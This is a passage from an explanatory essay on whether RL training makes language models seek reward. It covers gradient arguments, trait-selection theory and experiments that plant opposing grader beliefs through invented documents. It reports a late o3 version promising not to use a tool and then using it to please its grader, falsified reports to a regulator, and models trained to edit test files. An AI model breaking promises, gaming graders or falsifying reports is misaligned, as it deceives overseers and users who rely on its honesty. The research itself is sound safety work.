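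*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking. It supposes that each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and that the model can eventually master every task in either way. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, a its chance of success when it does, and b its chance when it doesn't. On a single task its expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b. In a simplified version of the model, gradient ascent on this reward pushes the log-odds of p and b (the logarithm of the odds, which can rise or fall without limit) by

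p(1 − p)(a − b) and (1 − p)b(1 − b).

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. Training's push towards reasoning about reward is about 0.002, while its push towards doing the task better without such reasoning is about 0.24, or 120 times as large. Ordinary skill improves much faster as a result. Once the success rate without reasoning about reward exceeds the rate with it, training starts to make reward-seeking less likely, even though reward-seeking had the better results at the start.

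Varied training can reverse this. Suppose there are 120 such tasks, the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely from each task to the others, and ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The small increases in the habit from all 120 tasks add up, so it starts out growing as fast as any ordinary skill. If the model began by reasoning about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, the same effect would require 1,200 tasks.

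The simulations in *Physics of RL* use less extreme assumptions and show a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Reward-seeking can dominate only if reasoning about reward improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does.

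Those conditions may not hold. A model that can't write the program gains nothing from knowing what a grader rewards, and one reader of the post objected that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill and not be worthwhile. The post's model rules this out by treating the two kinds of skill as separate. Another reader noted that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks without involving reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every general skill, and reward-seeking has to compete with all of them. Turner had already granted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more than any single task's skills, but he pointed out that such training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks.

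In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and several other laboratories offer a more general theory. Their formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Developers train language models on a very wide range of tasks, so this pressure probably exists, but finding out whether it has changed a particular model requires an experiment on that model.

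### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour because, when the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader does the same thing as a model that aims to help users. The two models behave differently only if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what users want.

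Stating the claim in a prompt works badly, because the model may treat the claim as false or the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models further on invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, that presented the claim as established fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents described what graders or users liked but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because a model could then have changed its behaviour by imitating that system.

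In a typical experiment, they made two copies of a model. One copy read that the grader prefers comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the result was a single difference:

gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

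A positive gap means the model sided with the grader, and a negative gap means it sided with the users. A gap near zero could mean that the model ignored the documents or that it gave both parties equal weight.

The opposing preferences are essential, as OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, also says in its account of the method. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. This happened in early trials, when a model taught to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and started using them.

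To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learned to please. For instance, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader, so the sign of a small gap may be weak evidence of what a particular round of training taught.

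### Promises and graders in o3

The main experiments used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a single training run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader on style. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the gap between how closely the models followed each side changed comparatively little. This is evidence that later versions weren't just better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened all the gaps. The trend towards the grader was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

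Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other had read that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

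| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that keeping its word would make the grader's tests fail. It then promised never to use the tool, and used it anyway. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript for its clarity, but the averages are consistent with it. The team found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

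The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

### Models trained to cheat

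Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks without checking how they passed the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

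The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why the models started following a grader's preferences in list-building, so they probably learned something more general about satisfying graders. The much smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 is hard to interpret. Redwood's researchers had the impression that the model had absorbed the training less deeply, but the documents were also about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to another company's model.

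In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have affected its behaviour as they affected o3's. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either. Their evidence of a rising trend comes from one training run of one model.

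### What a reward-seeking model is after

The experiment resembles the devaluation test on rats, because the model learns what its grader likes outside any coding task and so can't learn it by acting. A policy that had only stored which actions earned reward in training would act the same way after either set of documents. The late version of o3 acted very differently after each set, so its promise-breaking was more like a goal-directed action than a habit. The comparison isn't perfect, because further training could change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues assume that it didn't, without checking this broadly on unrelated tasks.

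The late version also comes close to passing Turner's test. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly gave up finishing the task, although it had also read that the leadership wanted the task finished. It seems to have chosen reward over the completed task. But a model might regard whatever the grader rewards as the real task and so see no conflict. Turner has since set a stricter standard for evidence that would prove him wrong. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it. Choosing the option a grader prefers doesn't meet that standard.

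Treating reward as the objective of the whole model would also be a mistake. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations. A model might think about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training, but rely on simple habits of politeness in conversation. There may be no single ranking of outcomes that fits its behaviour in both settings.

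There is some evidence that models represent graders internally and use the representation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, one of its language models, represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from tasks that are hard to cheat on. When researchers altered the model's activations to suppress its representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training and its behaviour changed, which was not true of some of the values that Luo and colleagues found. But the result doesn't show that the model compares options by how much reward each would bring. A rule such as "write whatever the grader likes" requires a belief about the grader but no search, so a model could be a reward-seeker without being an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

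A model's choices can also fail to reveal that it is seeking reward. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between graders and users in the prompt, one model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only its choice would have concluded that graders had no influence on it. The invented documents are meant to avoid this problem, but a more capable model might detect that a belief had been implanted and change its behaviour.

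The method also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that developers won't change some other goal it has. With either motive, it would follow the grader's preferences in these experiments. The two kinds of model might behave differently if they came to believe that scores no longer affected training or anything else, because only the one that valued approval for its own sake would still have a reason to score well.
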